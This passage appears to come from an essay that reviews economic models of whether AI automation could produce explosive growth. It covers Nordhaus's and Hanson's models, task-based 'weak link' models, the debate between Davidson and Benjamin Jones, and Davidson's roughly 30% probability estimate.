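Davidson and colleagues calibrated the paper's simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the simulation produces a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This can also happen when tasks are complements, meaning that the tasks people still do hold back the others, but only if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. If the other sectors stayed at 5% automation, human work would eventually limit growth.

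Davidson's 2021 report instead applied one φ to the whole economy and found that capital's share would have to reach about 0.75 in both goods and research. In the new model, the economy can pass the tipping point with one fully automated field and little automation elsewhere, because the outcome depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder in the fields that improve AI. A φ of −2.1 for the whole economy is therefore a much weaker objection to acceleration. But the forecast now depends on the returns to software research, which economists have measured only while people did most of the work and computing power was growing rapidly.

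## What if technology advances at a fixed pace, or some tasks stay with people?

The research-driven models depend on how quickly research gets harder, which is difficult to measure. The economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem in a 2021 paper by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, however much research anyone does. Davidson summarizes the model as:

Y = F(A × K, L)

F is the CES function, and A is now the productivity of capital, which grows at a constant rate g. Capital builds up as before, with s the share of output invested and d the fraction of capital that wears out. If σ is above 1, output approaches A × K. Capital then grows at the rate s × A − d, and output grows at

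s × A − d + g

Since A keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

Suppose people invest a share s = 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, technology improves by 2% a year, and A starts at 0.4, so that $1 of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Growth starts at 10% − 5% + 2%, or 7%. For growth to reach 30%, s × A has to rise from 10% to 33%. A must therefore increase 3.3-fold, which takes about 60 years. By then, output is roughly 16,000 times its starting level. Growth becomes explosive even though technology never advances faster than 2% a year. The 7% starting point assumes that capital already dominates production, and getting to that stage could take a very long time if σ is only slightly above 1.

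The result requires technology to improve capital. If it improved only labor, the production function would be F(K, A × L). (Davidson's web page has F(A × K, L) for this case, evidently a mistake.) Machines would still take over most production, but new machines would be no more productive than old ones. In the example, capital's productivity would stay at 0.4 and growth would settle at 5%.

Nordhaus also looked for signs that the American economy was moving toward explosive growth, such as a rising capital share. Five of his seven tests suggested that it wasn't, and the other two implied explosive growth around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not as evidence against it after 2050. The data end in 2014, so they contain almost nothing about current AI.

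### Land turns acceleration into a single step

Nordhaus's result depends on constant returns to capital and labor together. Davidson also considers a more conservative model, inspired by a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which land W is a fixed factor:

Y = (A × K)^α × L^β × W^(1−α−β)

If the workforce is constant and technology, A, grows at a fixed rate g, output grows at α times the sum of the growth rates of A and capital, K. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so both grow at αg/(1−α). Full automation adds labor's exponent, β, to capital's exponent, α. If α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and land's exponent is 0.1, capital's exponent rises to 0.9, and long-run growth rises from 0.67g to 9g and stays there. With g at 2%, growth rises from 1.3% to 18% a year.

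Most of the gain comes from the last part of automation. Automating half of labor's share would raise growth only to 3.7%. The outcome is also very sensitive to land's exponent, since a value of 0.05 would give growth of 19g, or 38%. Growth would also rise gradually. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy already near 18% growth closes only about half of its remaining gap to 18% every 30 years.

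Hanson's own calculation was more favorable to explosive growth because he treated computers as a separate kind of capital whose productivity doubles every two years. Replacing all labor with computers then raised growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

In the older models where growth comes from accumulating capital or skills, AI robots would make growth accelerate in some cases but not others. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, labor becomes more productive as total capital builds up, so robots would create increasing returns to capital and growth would accelerate. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, growth would accelerate if the robots' skills kept improving as human skills do, though with a fixed factor of production the acceleration would be limited to a single step. In Frankel's model, output is already proportional to capital, so robots would not make growth accelerate.

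### When every task is essential

These models all treat work as if it were of one kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) instead divides production into many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential, and doing some tasks extremely well cannot make up for doing others badly. In Davidson's example, machines make unlimited bread and cheese but a person has to put the cheese sandwiches together, so the number of sandwiches is limited by how many that person can assemble.

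In this model, the effect on growth depends on how automation continues. If machines take over some tasks and then no others, output rises for a while, but growth eventually falls back to its background rate.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays higher, because the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the long-run growth rate from automation is twice that fraction. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth, even if technology doesn't improve in any other way. Growth of 30% would require automating about 15% a year.

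Society would also have to build machines fast enough to do all this work. Growth cannot stay above s × A − d, which is 5% with the starting numbers from the Nordhaus example. For sustained 30% growth, A would have to be 1.4 instead of 0.4, or people would have to invest much more.

If the economy automates a rising fraction of its remaining tasks each year, growth can keep accelerating. Davidson's example is an economy that automates half of its tasks in the first year, two-thirds of the remainder in the second and three-quarters of the rest in the third. That brings the total to 50%, then 83%, then 96%. Some tasks are always left for people, but growth keeps rising as long as machines also become more productive. If machines eventually do every task, the model becomes the same as Nordhaus's with σ above 1.

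Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. With a constant number of researchers, an elasticity of 0.5 and a φ of −2.1, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year would add about 0.65 percentage points to technology growth, if research machines accumulate fast enough.

Capital's share of income can remain low in the model. In one simulation, it levels off at about one-third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on whatever still needs workers. A stable capital share is therefore weaker evidence against rapid automation than Nordhaus's tests suggest.

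Davidson points out that the model assumes displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks, which makes automation look more productive than it probably would be. He adds that the model handles new tasks poorly, because adding a task to it can only reduce output.

### How much growth could come before a bottleneck?

Suppose AI never automates the last 10% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally weighted tasks, output can rise at most tenfold, even if the other 90% of tasks become unlimited. The arithmetic is the same as for a journey with ten stages that each take the same time. If nine stages become instantaneous, the trip still takes a tenth of the original time. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor, and the limit becomes a hundredfold.

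At 30% growth a year, output takes about 9 years to increase tenfold and about 18 years to increase a hundredfold. Only the hundredfold increase would meet Davidson's requirement that explosive growth last more than ten years. Both durations are optimistic, because the bottleneck slows growth long before output reaches its limit. When output is at half its limit, automated tasks account for only half of income, so their output has to grow by 60% a year to keep total output growing at 30%.

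This supports Davidson's reply that a few unautomated tasks would not rule out a period of explosive growth. He also argues that such tasks might not remain for long, because people have a finite set of abilities, AI systems could put enormous effort into automating whatever was left, and companies could reorganize work to avoid the tasks that machines cannot do.

Some tasks might stay with people because customers want a human carer or priest. Davidson doubts that this alone would prevent explosive growth, since one group without the preference could grow explosively by itself. For the preference to prevent explosive growth in the model, spending on human tasks would also have to approach 100% of income, leaving almost nothing for automated production of weapons or control of resources. He thinks it unlikely that every country would give up power this way. This is a good reply to bottlenecks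 that come from preferences, but it doesn't address tasks that machines can't do.

Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the task model, reviewed Davidson's study and considered 30% growth "very unlikely". He pointed out that computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without accelerating overall growth. As calculations became cheap, overall growth came to depend little on them and more on activities that improve slowly, such as travel and medical care.

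Jones also questioned whether automating every task would be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars can replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone to their destination faster, and may cause more traffic. Aghion and colleagues had warned that physical limits on a single essential task could hold back the whole economy. Davidson replied that growth could continue at s × A − d even after technology reached its ceiling. Jones's example is a problem for that reply, which is true only if more machines always produce more of everything people want.

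In the exchange that followed, Davidson suggested that incomes could rise a long way without new kinds of goods. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, which is 18 years of growth at 30%. Jones replied that this depends on poor countries catching up, which often fails because of bad government rather than a lack of technology. Davidson's claim that this growth would need little new infrastructure also seems doubtful, since people who spend $1 million a year tend to have large houses, and giving everyone that lifestyle would mean building billions of them.

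Davidson's other suggestion was that AI could provide unlimited expert services, such as medical advice, teaching and legal work. Jones answered that the price of these services would collapse as their quantity rose. By his calculation, making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, found that output would become four times as large. Jones didn't state his elasticity, but 50% corresponds to about 0.37 if workers stay where they are. The limits vary enormously within this range:

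| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks unlimited, workers stay | 90% unlimited, workers stay | 90% unlimited, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3.9 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The disagreement is partly about a number that economists could try to measure, and partly about how quickly workers could change jobs. Jones and Davidson moved closer together during their exchange. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely. Davidson added that 30% growth might last longer if consumption by AI systems and robots were counted along with human consumption.

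### What past automation suggests

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) test a similar model against American data. (Charles Jones also worked on the 2017 task model.) Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks "weak links". In their model, a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people. In the sectors they studied, the difference was at least three percentage points a year.

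They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have contributed little, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

Jones and Tonetti then add automated research and simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, this happens only once machines take over the last weak links.

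The historical simulation seriously challenges Davidson's hope of very fast growth before automation is complete, but it assumes that AI will resemble earlier automation, which is the point in dispute. The estimates are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic".

### What level of AI would be enough?

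Davidson's models suggest different conditions for explosive growth: enough automation to push the capital share past a tipping point, a σ above 1, or very rapid automation of individual tasks. He puts the most weight on the last. On that view, AI could produce explosive growth without replacing people perfectly, as long as it greatly sped up automation in production, research and the introduction of new technologies.

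For his forecast, Davidson simplified this to a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. Such an AI has no body, but he expected it to lead quickly to the necessary robots. Companies would still have to build them, so this assumption about speed matters a great deal if physical tasks limit growth.

In Appendix G, Davidson allows 20 years for growth to speed up, so the virtual worker has to arrive by 2080 for growth to become explosive by 2100. He puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 45%, based mostly on Cotra's forecast, with less weight on expert surveys and his own earlier work on AI timelines.

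He then gives an 80% chance that AI robots would tend to cause explosive growth. He starts from his 80% confidence in theories where ideas drive growth, raises it to 90% because some other models make the same prediction, then lowers it back to 80% in case none of the models holds once machines can replace everyone. He also gives a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck, such as regulation, scarce materials or slow experiments, prevents this growth. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives 60%.

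The chance of both the virtual worker and explosive growth is therefore 45% × 60%, or 27%. Adding a small chance of explosive growth from other causes brings the total to about 28%, which Davidson rounds to 30%. If a bottleneck did prevent explosive growth, he thought there was an 80% chance that growth would pass 5% a year first.

The 75% is the least well supported of these numbers, since Davidson says he did very little research on bottlenecks. Lowering it to 50%, which the work on weak links might justify, would reduce the overall probability to about 20%. On the other hand, he says he would have put the probability of explosive growth given AI robots at 75% instead of 60% if he hadn't split the question up.

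The 45% now looks too low. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the tasks the models can complete is growing rapidly. But these are largely software tasks, which are only part of what a virtual worker would do.

Faster coding alone would not remove the bottlenecks in research. AI already writes a large share of new code at companies such as Google, but in the task model, people limit progress as long as they do some of the essential work. Even if a virtual worker were certain to arrive by 2080, Davidson's other estimates would imply only a 60% chance of explosive growth.
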